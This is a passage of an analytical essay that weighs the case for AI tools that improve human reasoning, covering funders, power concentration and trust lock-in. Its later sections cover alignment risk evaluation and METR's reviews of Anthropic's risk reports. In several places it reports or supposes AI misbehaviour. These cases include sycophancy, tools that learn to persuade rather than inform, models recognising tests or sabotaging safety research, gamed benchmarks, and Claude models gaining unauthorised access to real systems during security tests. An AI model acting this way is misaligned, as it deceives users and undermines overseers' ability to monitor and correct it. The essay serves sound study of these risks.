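80,000 Hours illustrates that delay with the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived in late 2020 although researchers had proved the underlying technology in the mid-2000s. The example is slightly unfair, since nobody could have made the vaccine before the virus appeared, but it shows that a workable technology can exist for many years before its most valuable use.

#### What speeds up a tool

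Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose several ways to make an application arrive sooner. People could collect specialised data, such as well-documented past mistakes for training a system that warns decision-makers about similar ones. They could write a benchmark for automated negotiation, because developers tend to improve whatever they can measure. They could build scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and breaks its task into steps. Or they could work on obstacles outside the model, such as a clumsy interface or officials' fears about privacy.

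Later models may make much of this work useless. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) says that strong, lasting boosts are hard to achieve, and notes that deep learning made earlier generations of translation software obsolete. It advises aiming for gains over a short period or investing in things that outlast particular models, such as good datasets.

Finnveden has a similar test for whether a project is durable. The project should address a problem that more computing power won't solve by default and that industry isn't already trying hard to solve. One project he thinks passes is running experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when the answer is hard to check. Another is using AI to generate and resolve many forecasting questions.

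He also gives a reason to start early that doesn't depend on a race between capabilities. People may agree to trust an AI method before they know which side of a controversy it will support, but once it has contradicted them, they have a motive to call it unreliable. A trusted institution also needs years to build its reputation. This seems a better argument for early work than the prospect of having a piece of software a few months sooner, because a later model can replace the software but can't supply the missing years of track record.

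### Premise 4: the market will provide too few tools

Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to put some effort into accuracy. Customers notice when a research assistant invents a court case, so companies have good reason to prevent it. Subtler errors and biases may do a lot of harm to the reasoning of people who rely on the model without hurting sales. Companies may even have an incentive to allow some sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, because mild flattery often leaves customers more satisfied.

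Commercial demand also varies between kinds of tool. 80,000 Hours points out that traders will pay for forecasts that make them money, but far fewer customers will pay for forecasts on other subjects or for sophisticated help with ethical questions.

The obvious objection is that companies will build the tools anyway. They have already built the leading AI forecasters and the largest AI writer of Community Notes.

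Forethought takes seriously the objection that the market might already have filled the best opportunities. A charity that fills one may only displace a company that would have done the same work. And if AI makes software development much cheaper, someone could later copy an expensive project for very little. Forethought replies that these adjustments might take a year or two, which may be long enough to matter, and that funders can choose areas where demand is weak or where progress needs slow human input. Funders can also show that a tool is valuable and then let companies take over. 80,000 Hours adds that if we wait, good tools might come only after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) has arrived, when it might be too late to use them.

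These replies are sound, but they support only some tools. A charity building an accurate general forecaster today would be competing with several well-funded companies, so its money would be better spent on argument analysers and independent tests for sycophancy. In its request for proposals, however, Coefficient Giving was more confident about forecasting than about its broader category of "sound reasoning" and expected to fund more forecasting projects. Some of the forecasting work it asked for is still scarce, including conditional forecasts that could guide a policy and tools that break a vague question like "What will be the overall effect of X?" into parts that a forecaster can answer.

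### Premise 5: people can build the tools without consent

Technological progress needs only one successful developer. Forethought observes that this makes AI hard to slow down, because if one investor or company holds back, another may step in. It also makes useful applications easier to speed up, because people who want one can build it themselves. Speeding up a useful application also provokes less opposition than slowing AI down. Almost everyone welcomes a good fact-checker, whereas a slowdown would delay technologies that many people are working hard on, and that delay can do real harm.

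Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see another advantage of building tools over political work. People can build tools in parallel, whereas political campaigners often compete over a few important means of influence.

All of this applies to building a tool, but people still have to agree to use it. A small team can build an adviser for treaty negotiators without anyone's permission, but it can't make the negotiators use it. Douglas lists adoption as a challenge and expects it to be especially hard in international coordination and democratic oversight, where good judgement might matter most. He also suspects that the best version of his proposal would give people some direct influence and power as well as aids to reasoning, though he says he is confused about how central this is. If he is right, the work would itself need other people's agreement.

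#### Whether the work speeds up AI in general

People who can build a tool without anyone's consent can also do harm that way. The most common worry is that better tools will speed up AI in general and leave less time to prepare for it. A forecasting project might, for example, produce useful training data or attract investors. 80,000 Hours mentions the more specific danger that a model trained to forecast well might become better at planning, which would help it act against people. They see fact-checking as safer.

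Coefficient Giving considered the risk and concluded that its grants would probably do more good than harm. Its reasons were that the funding was modest, that it went to particular uses rather than to fundamental improvements in models, and that the work tended to make models more transparent, better calibrated and more truthful. It also tried to define its request to avoid rewarding the development of agentic or deceptive abilities.

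Forethought adds that a peripheral application, such as a negotiation aid, probably has a tiny net effect on the pace of AI. It speeds AI up by creating some excitement, which attracts money, and slows it down by drawing talented people away from more central AI research. Automated research tools are a harder case, because methods that automate one field may also work in others. For those tools, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having them sooner against the value of the time lost to faster AI progress.

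Finnveden's essay makes what may be the most helpful distinction here, between work that increases what a model can do, including things nobody has yet got it to do, and work that helps people draw out abilities the model already has. He prefers the second kind because a misaligned model could use hidden abilities in a takeover, whereas people who can draw those abilities out understand the danger better and can use them for supervision.

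The reply that the spending is small is correct, since ten million dollars is very little compared with the billions going into AI. But it is then unclear why so small a sum should noticeably improve the world's judgement. 80,000 Hours answers that only a handful of projects were building such tools, so one more could make a large difference. That argument gets weaker in any area where companies start building them too.

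### How the limits on the tools are changing

What supporters should do now depends on what limits the tools. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which Forethought published in April 2026, gives the most developed account of these limits. According to the paper, the main limit has already shifted from the quality of the models to the effort people put into building tools with them. Forethought expects this limit to ease too, because AI is taking over more of the work of research and software development. Three other limits would then matter more.

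If AI systems do most of the work of developing epistemic tools, anyone with a large computing budget can get better tools by spending it on running AI researchers, carrying out their experiments and perhaps training specialised models. The best tools might then come from whoever can spend the most on computing.

People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others have adopted. Early products can therefore shape what people rely on for years, even when those products don't deserve that trust.

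Developers need some way to tell whether a tool's answers are good. AI has become so good at programming partly because people can check whether a program works. Forecasts can also be checked eventually. It is much harder to tell whether a philosophical distinction has clarified a problem or merely satisfied the reader. Human judges can assess such answers, but their time becomes relatively more expensive as AI takes over other work. AI judges are cheaper, but someone must then ensure that their errors shrink rather than compound as one system trains the next.

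These limits affect some tools more than others. Forethought expects automated forecasters to improve without serious ground truth problems and to win users through their track records. Trust is the main difficulty for tools that track misinformation. Automated conceptual research has the worst ground truth problem, because a system trained to produce answers that people find helpful could easily learn to persuade them instead.

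This account changes what a small organisation should do. Forethought suggests collecting data that takes human time to gather, such as people's judgements about what a wise decision looks like, or recordings of researchers' internal discussions. For forecasting, it recommends models with strict historical cutoffs, so that researchers can test methods on questions whose answers the models don't know. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money focus on publicly evaluating other people's tools, which could be cheaper than building rival ones.

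It also casts doubt on the claim that anyone can do this work alone. If computing power becomes the main limit, supporters will need backing from frontier developers, governments or very rich donors, so Forethought lists building their interest as a task for today. Finnveden gave similar advice in 2024. He wanted to show AI companies and governments early what AI advice could do, partly because they would have the best access to powerful models and partly because he cared most about their decisions. The freedom to build without permission may be an advantage only for the next few years.

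### How much priority supporters ask for

Among those who give numbers, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt ask for the most. They think perhaps around 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be making AI applications a focus, and that it could easily make sense for more than half of the field to work on related projects once the applications are a big deal.

These figures also cover Forethought's other two categories, coordination tools and applications aimed at particular risks. Someone could accept the full 30% and spend nearly all of it on automating alignment research and almost nothing on fact-checkers. People who cite the figure in favour of epistemic tools should mention that it covers all three categories.

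80,000 Hours asks for much less, just a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people. It classes the area as "sometimes recommended" and tells readers that they might do even more good on one of its top priority problems. It is cautious because the field has few ready-made jobs and no well-tested path to impact. It expects some projects to achieve very little and a few to do harm. It also notes that it might underrate the area and that Forethought is more optimistic.

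Douglas makes the most ambitious comparison. He thinks massively increasing collective reasoning and coordination should plausibly be a core strategy for reducing existential risk, potentially an even higher priority than technical alignment. His more modest immediate proposal is to map out what a sufficiently capable society would look like, whether it is feasible and what it would take to get there. In replies to comments, he judged the approach very hard but not obviously harder than aligning powerful AIs, and likely to complement that work.

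So the supporters agree on the direction and differ enormously on the amount. None of them gives a figure for epistemic tools alone.

### Who has paid for the work

Compared with these requests, the known grants are small. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks from July to October 2025 and offered each fellow a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000. The foundation described it as a cross between a research fellowship and a startup incubator, and said the work could be decisive in averting existential risk. Fellows were to plan and prototype tools for reasoning and coordination, then present them to possible funders. Later, in an exchange on Forethought's newsletter, an organiser reported that several projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, and that the foundation had not decided whether to hold more fellowships.

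Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8 million to $10 million and expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Its rationale, which was close to Finnveden's, was that officials and executives would have to make unfamiliar decisions about AI under time pressure, and that their mistakes could be catastrophic. In late February 2026, as it wound down its Forecasting Fund, it said it expected to support fewer projects than it had announced.

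Other money has come from funders whose aims only partly overlap with AI safety. In 2026, Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* introduced its largest group of projects so far. A track run with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation, accounts for 33 of them. One maps whether several sources support a claim, dispute it or if it rests on a single source. Another tests whether the evidence an AI forecaster retrieves improves its forecasts. An earlier round, described in Cosmos Institute's *Project Grants, AI and Truth-Seeking*, offered $1 million in cash and computing credits, mostly in grants of $1,000 to $10,000 for 90-day prototypes. Cosmos describes its purpose as human autonomy and truth-seeking, and says its projects sometimes fall outside the dominant approaches in AI safety. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* also invites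 work on automated forecasting and on AI assistants for scientific research.

The Future of Life Foundation followed its fellowship with a competition in the summer of 2026 and set aside about $200,000 for prizes. Entrants had to find ways to use AI to build reliable bodies of knowledge that others could check and extend. The test cases were the origin of COVID-19, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole, and the health effects of eating eggs. The origin of COVID-19 was a demanding test because six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence had reached results spanning 23 orders of magnitude.

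The foundation also hopes to use the results in setting its own strategy and priorities, and thinks great work could move millions of dollars a year. The case for a particular tool is often made without identifying a decision-maker like this.

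## Conflicting aims, unequal access and misplaced trust

Better tools could still do harm even if all five premises are true. The argument assumes that the first people to get the tools will use them for ends that others share, and that the tools will deserve the trust people place in them. Some of the field's own supporters doubt this and think the published plans are naive about how the work could backfire.

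### Unequal access

Access to epistemic tools may be less equal than access to a technology like Gmail, which is the same for a billionaire and a schoolteacher. Many epistemic tools give better answers when the user spends more on computing. A hedge fund could run a scenario planner a million times on a question for which a small charity can afford a hundred runs.

An advantage like this can grow, because the fund can spend some of the money it makes from better forecasts on computing that improves its forecasts further. Forethought calls this epistemic power concentration and says it is somewhat worried.

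Tools that help people coordinate have a similar problem. AI might one day help a whole society reach sensible decisions by bargaining, but five companies can adopt a negotiation tool much sooner than fifty million voters can. The companies might use it to fix prices, and a group of officers might use it to plan a coup.

Outsiders have some defences against deals that concentrate power. Such a deal is often easier to recognise than to devise, and the people who would lose from it have a strong reason to block it. But to do that, they have to see the deal and know what to look for.

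The usual reply is that builders should choose their users and uses with care. Some tools help honest people more than dishonest ones. Forethought's *AI impacts on epistemics* (2026) gives the example of provenance tracing, which shows where a claim came from. Politicians might respond with subtler language, but provenance is hard to fake, so the public would still gain. A general strategic planning tool doesn't favour honest users in this way. A funder would need to know which tools do, but Forethought says it hasn't explored this area deeply.

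### Reasons to resist the truth

Telling people the truth can be a hostile act, because many groups hold together partly through shared false beliefs. If a stranger talks a child out of the family's religion, the child may lose a good deal. An adult who stops believing what all their friends believe about politics risks a milder loss of the same kind. People who face such losses will understandably fight back.

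People also have good reason to distrust a brilliant argument, since many movements have argued very convincingly for terrible things. Someone who can't find the flaw in an argument for an absurd conclusion may still sensibly refuse to act on it, a habit known as epistemic learned helplessness. Courts do something similar when they exclude certain kinds of evidence. AI makes the habit more reasonable because it can write a seemingly faultless case for either side.

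Even an accurate tool can favour one side. Election results often depend on what voters think the election is about. A fact-checker that examined only claims about immigration could get every verdict right and still help whichever party wanted people thinking about immigration.

Procedures for making decisions together aren't neutral either. Suppose three parties have 40%, 35% and 25% of the vote in every district. If the leading candidate in each district wins the seat, the largest party takes every seat. If seats are proportional to votes, it takes 40% of the seats, and the other two parties can govern without it. An AI system that runs a citizens' assembly makes similar procedural choices when it decides which options to list and when to end the discussion.

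This isn't a decisive objection, since people accept election results under rules that aren't neutral. Some supporters also suggest keeping the tools away from beliefs that people have built their lives on, and using them instead on political and scientific fads and on leaders who betray their own followers. That seems wise, but it limits what the tools can achieve, because the falsehoods that lead to war are often ones that a whole nation has come to identify with.

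### Tools that miss the decisions that matter

The label "AI for epistemics" is so broad that nearly any startup with a research assistant could claim it. Funding dozens of them will probably produce a few successes and will train people who can build better things later. But if good intentions lead to restraint on AI, they will probably do so mainly through democratic oversight and international agreements, which are slow by design to adopt new technology, so an excellent app for reading the news might not affect either.

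Deliberation tools show how a vague goal can hide this. AI could help a hundred thousand citizens discuss a policy and agree on a statement most of them endorse, which would ease an old limitation of democracy. But if AI has already replaced the workers and soldiers whose cooperation gave the public its power, the government can ignore the statement. Supporters answer that deliberation could help people use their leverage while they still have some, and so slow its loss. That is fair, but the tools would have to be available and adopted before the leverage is gone.

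Others would give up on the general public and focus on a few officials and legislators. That is more practical, and it fits Finnveden's suggestion to start with the people whose decisions matter most. But it also gives the best advice to people who already have power, which is a problem if the danger is that they will take more.

### Error and conflict

A measurement can settle a disagreement between two engineers about why a bridge is sagging, but it can't settle a dispute between two heirs who both want the family house. An accurate valuation may only make the heirs fight harder.

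Mistake theory sees politics as error. People who hold this view think most political disputes are like the one about the bridge, so they propose evidence, expertise and better procedures. People who see politics as conflict think most disputes are like the one about the house, and they ask who wants what and who has the power to get it. The case for epistemic tools relies heavily on mistake theory. It is partly right, since many powerful people do seem to misjudge the danger from AI, but some people understand the danger well and want something else.

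For any particular person, we can ask whether some fact would change their choice.

#### The person who wants to live longer

As Douglas noted, some people would accept the danger for the sake of medical advances that might save them. Take an old person who cares only about their own survival. Let *p* be the chance that AI built now kills everyone, *q* the chance if people wait ten years to build it, and *d* the chance that this person dies of something else during the wait. They prefer AI now if

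1 − p > (1 − d)(1 − q)

Suppose *q* is 5% and *d* is 30%. The right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, so the old person wants AI now unless the risk is above 33.5%. For an equally selfish 30-year-old with only a 1% chance of dying during the wait, the threshold is about 6%.

Now suppose both of them think the risk is 5% when it is really 20%. Both want AI now. If a trusted forecaster tells them the true figure, only the young person changes sides. It would take a much more alarming fact to change the old person's mind.

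Compensation can also change the old person's choice. Proposals include paying older people for the risk they bear by waiting, and cryonics, which means freezing a body in the hope that later medicine can revive it. Nobody knows whether cryonics works. If it had a 50% chance of working, the old person's risk from waiting would fall from 30% to 15%, and their threshold would fall from 33.5% to about 19%. They would then agree to wait if they knew that the true risk was 20%, but without that knowledge they would still want AI now. In this example, changing their decision takes both information and compensation.

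#### Other people who are not mistaken

Some nationalists want above all for their own country to win the AI race, and would rather everyone died than the enemy won. If they believe that stopping would let the enemy win, they won't stop however great they think the danger is. Facts about the enemy might change their minds, such as proof that it has stopped too or evidence that life under its rule would be bearable.

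A few people want to fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Discoveries about which physical systems feel pleasure would change what they tried to build, but only a change in their values would make them give up the project.

A ruling party may block a reform that its own members would support if they didn't know who would be in power. The party correctly sees that it would lose seats under the reform, so giving it more information won't help. More information might help voters, though, if they can remove the party.

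A factual error can also look like a conflict of aims. A person may support a war because they believe that a neighbouring people plans to exterminate their own. Such a belief can start a war even when it is false. Hearing the truth from someone they trusted would change that person's choice, but it would not change the choice of a leader who had invented the threat.

#### Bargaining

People with different aims can still make a deal without changing their values. Forethought describes automated negotiation, in which AI systems act for each party and trusted neutral systems help them find complicated bargains within minutes. For example, older people might accept a delay in general AI in return for faster work on medical uses.

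The economist Ronald Coase imagined a world in which bargaining costs nothing, so that people harmed by an activity can always make a deal with those who profit from it. A reader of Cosmos Institute's blog objected that AI might take us further from this world. Someone with a more powerful AI agent could cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforces contracts. AI agents might also differ in intelligence much more than people do, and rich people would then win most of the bargains.

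A neutral negotiator could reduce this advantage, if the weaker party had reason to believe it was neutral. But the parties also need something to trade, and it is hard to say what would persuade someone whose mother is dying to wait ten years. A coalition for caution will probably have to leave some people out and will then need the power to overrule them, which better reasoning alone doesn't provide.

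### Tools that mislead without anyone noticing

So far the tools have been accurate. Forethought's two biggest worries about rapid progress concern tools that aren't.

It calls one of them epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing. This could happen without malice. If developers train an AI on people's ratings of its answers about ethics, it may learn to sound wise and agree with the rater. The ratings rise, and everyone thinks the tool is improving. This is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it.

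Developers can quickly and easily test whether an AI pleases people and whether its programs work. They get much less feedback on whether its answers about philosophy and long-range strategy are right, so its ability to convince people on these subjects could improve faster than its ability to answer correctly.

In Forethought's example, people relying on bad advice might hand over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat digital minds that are. An AI adviser could cause either error without having aims of its own. A misaligned AI that sought power could do worse by deliberately misleading people wherever they couldn't check its answers.

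Forecasting is safer but not risk-free. A forecaster that everyone trusts could affect what it predicts. If it predicted that a bank would fail, for example, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure. Forethought thinks AI forecasters would have to be very highly trusted before this became a serious problem, so there is plenty of time to prepare.

### Early trust in a poor tool

Forethought's other main worry is trust lock-in, in which many people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust and better tools can't displace it. Someone with a political agenda might build an apparently neutral adviser to manipulate its users. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre product will arrive early, attract many users, and then recommend itself and disparage its rivals because its maker wants to keep those customers.

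Forethought points out that bad reasoning has often included defenses against correction. Cults tell members to cut off friends who ask questions. Scientology treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. AI adds a new way for errors to persist, because developers train later models partly on text that earlier models wrote.

Distortion used to have natural limits because it took many willing helpers, some of whom eventually refused, and because people learned to recognise new tricks. AI could replace the helpers and change the tricks faster than people learn to recognise them.

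*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which is openly speculative, describes a more private version, in which people's own AI systems help them preserve false beliefs indefinitely. Its central question is whether an AI that rationalises a bad belief could beat one that argues for a better belief. The answer may depend on whether the person ever listens to the AI arguing for the better belief.

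Lock-in seems least likely for forecasters, since a better newcomer can win a tournament, whereas no such contest exists for tools that judge whether rhetoric is misleading.

#### Open and auditable tools

Forethought's main remedy for lock-in is to let outsiders inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves. People who disagree about which tools to trust could then consult an audit trail, and developers would have less to gain from building misleading tools.

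Audits would be good at catching some faults, such as a hidden instruction to favour one party or an adviser's excessive praise for its maker's products. But an auditor who doesn't know the right answer to a moral question can't tell whether the tool has got it wrong. Openness is therefore a much better remedy for lock-in than for epistemic misalignment. Forethought admits that it has no clear picture of how to solve epistemic misalignment.

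Forethought's advice on timing is more debatable. For tools whose main obstacle is adoption, it recommends getting early versions into use even if they aren't yet very good. This seems likely to cause lock-in. Forethought replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, and that it might be bad if the people who worry about lock-in held back. That is reasonable if those people do build more trustworthy tools, but developers tend to believe their own tools are more trustworthy than others'.

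### Loss of skill

People who let AI do their thinking may get worse at it. Forethought treats this dependence as a lesser concern, but it makes the others worse. An official who has written policy briefings for twenty years may notice that an AI briefing has left out the best objection, but a successor who has only ever read AI briefings probably won't.

Developers face a further problem because they rely on human judgement to assess tools on questions without an answer key. If people lose that judgement by using the tools, developers lose their best way of detecting the tools' failures. How quickly this might happen is an open question and probably depends on the tools' design. A tool that shows its evidence and asks for the user's view first should do less damage than one that only gives a verdict.

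### Whether the tools spread power or concentrate it

Rose Hadshar (2026), in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, presents arguments that epistemic tools would make it harder for anyone to seize power. She wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately included only arguments in favour, so it is not an overall assessment.

She starts with history, arguing that control of information has mattered in many coups and in many democracies that decayed. She cites Boese and colleagues, who found that freedom of expression and the freedoms of civil society usually weaken first when democracies decay, though other scholars think that rulers attack the courts first. She also cites Singh's argument that a coup is a coordination game. Officers want to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do, and plotters try to make their success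 look certain.

Her main argument is that people who correctly understood their own interests would block several ways of undermining a democracy. She takes four from Riedl and colleagues:

- A strong party captures the legislature, as in Hungary.
- A populist president overrides other institutions by appealing directly to voters, as in Venezuela.
- An executive grabs power while the opposition is weak, as in Tunisia.
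- Elites collude, as in Guatemala.

The first two need a majority, and well-informed voters would refuse to supply one unless they stood to gain. Courts and legislatures also pay attention to public opinion, so they would resist more firmly. But Hadshar concedes that an executive might be powerful enough to ignore the public, or might collude with powerful private actors. AI could make those routes in particular much easier by replacing the soldiers and officials who might have refused to help. Still, she asks why a well-informed public wouldn't have seen this coming and organised against it. The public would need to organise early, while it still had some power.

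The tools can help even if only some people use them. Journalists could use AI to examine satellite images and company records, and lawyers could use it to trace where a minister's claims came from. Hadshar adds that forecasting and scenario planning could help even if only influential elites adopted them, though she notes that both also have harmful uses.

That last concession also supports the reverse argument. The president's office can use a scenario planner as well as the opposition can, and it can probably afford more simulations. A tool that showed officers what their colleagues really thought could stop a coup that depended on bluff, but it could also let plotters confirm that they had enough support. Forethought considers that elites might keep very good information for themselves and leave everyone else confused, or that the elites' own AI systems might learn from the same polluted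 information and mislead them too. It doesn't know which is more likely.

So the tools have no fixed effect on power, and who gets them first matters a great deal. Someone who wants to prevent a power grab has a fairly good case for equipping investigative journalists, courts and legislative staff, and a much weaker case for a general strategic planner that anyone with enough money can buy. Hadshar also argues that many other plans depend on governments or AI companies' policies, and that epistemic tools might still work if both failed. This is a good reason to have some of these tools, but a tool that runs on a frontier developer's model will stop working if the developer withdraws access.

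## Technical alignment: missing methods and missing knowledge of the risk

Even if tools for better reasoning were accurate, honest and equally available to everyone, many people who work on alignment would still want the next million dollars to go elsewhere. Nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people, and even a perfect public understanding of that fact would not by itself provide a method.

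### A well-informed world without a method

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold the best-known version of this view. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is their conclusion, and "it" means superintelligence, AI that outdoes people at almost every kind of thinking. They argue that training leaves a system with aims nobody chose, and that engineers can't correct this by trial and error because the first failure of a powerful enough system would leave nobody to try again.

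In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith interprets MIRI's leaders as thinking that human researchers can't make enough progress unless their abilities are first enhanced. His own examples of enhancement include brain-computer interfaces and whole-brain emulation in software. Enhancement would probably take a long time, so on this view a sustained global pause is needed in the meantime.

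Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which he first wrote for colleagues there. Asked to choose between what Claude 3 Opus (an older Anthropic model) would want on reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably pick Claude, though it would be close. One reason to share his worry is that people can still check much of what a current model does, but methods that rely on checking may fail once the work is too hard for them to check.

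A world that fully understood the risk but had no alignment method would have to choose between building a system it couldn't control and not building it. Understanding the risk would still be valuable, because a world that didn't understand it would probably build the system. Findings about the risk wouldn't provide an alignment technique, but they could lead people to stop instead of build, and that change is more valuable the harder alignment is.

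Stopping development gives people time to look for a method but doesn't produce one, and the time lasts only as long as everyone who could build the system holds back. Someone who thinks a long pause is impossible should care mostly about the method, while someone who thinks nobody will find the method in time should care mostly about the pause. Knowledge could still help in either case, but it isn't the only thing missing.

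How hard alignment will be is also unknown. Hubinger likes a graph by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, that sets out different levels of difficulty. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judges the company's whole strategy by this question. He thinks the strategy looks good if the problems are difficult but within reach of Anthropic's approaches, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. A reliable answer would settle much of the argument over priorities, but a fact-checker can't look it up, because most of the evidence has to come from experiments on models.

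### Methods, measurements and restraint

Carlsmith describes three "security factors" that a society needs. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

A new alignment technique counts as safety progress. In the earlier release example, the test is risk evaluation, and not releasing an unsafe model after a bad result is restraint. The objection about missing methods is about safety progress, so it doesn't count against work on risk evaluation.

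Carlsmith also answers the objection directly by proposing to get the method from AI. AI systems already help researchers grade outputs, label parts of a model's internal workings and spot cheating. He expects later systems to propose alignment experiments, run them and interpret the results. The danger, in his account, is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces more capable AI. If this loop runs fast enough, it leads to what people call an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith wants a second loop to keep pace, in which AI systems that are safe enough to use help make the next ones safe.

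A pause of limited length would achieve the most in a "sweet spot", when AI can greatly improve safety work but can't yet disempower humanity, because AI could do safety work throughout the pause. Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot exists or would last, and he thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race to the brink and brake at the last second. But he puts a large burden of proof on anyone who would give up on AI help in advance. Most of his essay series is about safety progress, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses restraint. In that essay, he discloses that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself.

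His burden of proof seems reasonable, since nobody has yet made a serious attempt and failed. His plan also makes risk evaluation more important, because developers would have to know whether their models were still in the sweet spot and whether a model doing alignment research was secretly sabotaging it.

General reasoning tools have a modest place in this scheme. Carlsmith singles out forecasting within risk evaluation because it provides concrete, numerical feedback. But he puts society's overall standard of reasoning, along with its health, wealth and institutions, into a catch-all factor called "backdrop capacity". That factor affects loss of control more diffusely, and he doubts that people focused on safety should actively work on it. So someone can agree that AI could greatly improve human judgement and still prefer to fund a test for deception.

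### What METR could not rule out

A recent exchange between Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models, indicates how poor the measurements are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are probably not hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

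Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim about unnoticed misalignment:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
- the particular training that the new models received
- an assessment of those models' alignment

In Anthropic's wording, each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each reason is three times as likely to appear if the model is aligned as if it is not. Four independent reasons lower the odds to 1 to 324, or about 0.3%. But if a single fault could explain all four, they count as one reason, and the chance falls only to about 8%.

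A model's ability to recognise tests might be such a fault. Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes. METR (2026) had raised the same worry in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model.

METR's review of the August report came out on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them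 to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

Anthropic and METR therefore agree about July, but they can't both rely on the same argument later. Limited capability stops being reassuring once models become more capable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

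As in the release example, a good test is worth far more to a developer that is unsure whether its model is safe than to one that is almost sure it is. If METR is right, developers are becoming less sure, and they don't have a test they can trust. A developer that would hold back a dangerous model needs only a more accurate belief about its model to decide better, not new aims or powers. Risk evaluation is then an epistemic bottleneck, at least for developers and regulators who would act on evidence that a model is dangerous.

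Two other reviews by METR follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that an earlier set of Anthropic models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to show this. The report relied partly on a small survey about how the model was used, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on that report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

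In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. But a developer that can't tell when it has crossed the threshold loses most of the benefit of having one.

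### General tools, specialised tests and access

An argument analyser might well have caught the miscounted survey answer if Anthropic had given it the survey results. Getting access to such material is often harder than analysing it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a great deal of private information, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but an AI adviser working for a legislator would have only the evidence that wasn't redacted.

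Access wasn't sufficient either. METR saw the redacted material, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about what to conclude from it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to game them. She thinks it is premature to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute.

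She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them. They should publish enough of their evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions. Companies could then try each other's safety methods, which they rarely share in private. Independent scientists, who have less to gain from speed, could join the discussion. Everyone could also tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one.

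Part of risk evaluation also lacks a method. To learn how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being watched, researchers first have to invent a test that it doesn't recognise. Knowledge is missing too, but researchers with models to experiment on are much better placed to supply it than people with a better briefing tool.

General AI systems can still help when there is too much material for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by using an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth later, while assembling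 transcripts to share with METR, in a set that the search had missed.

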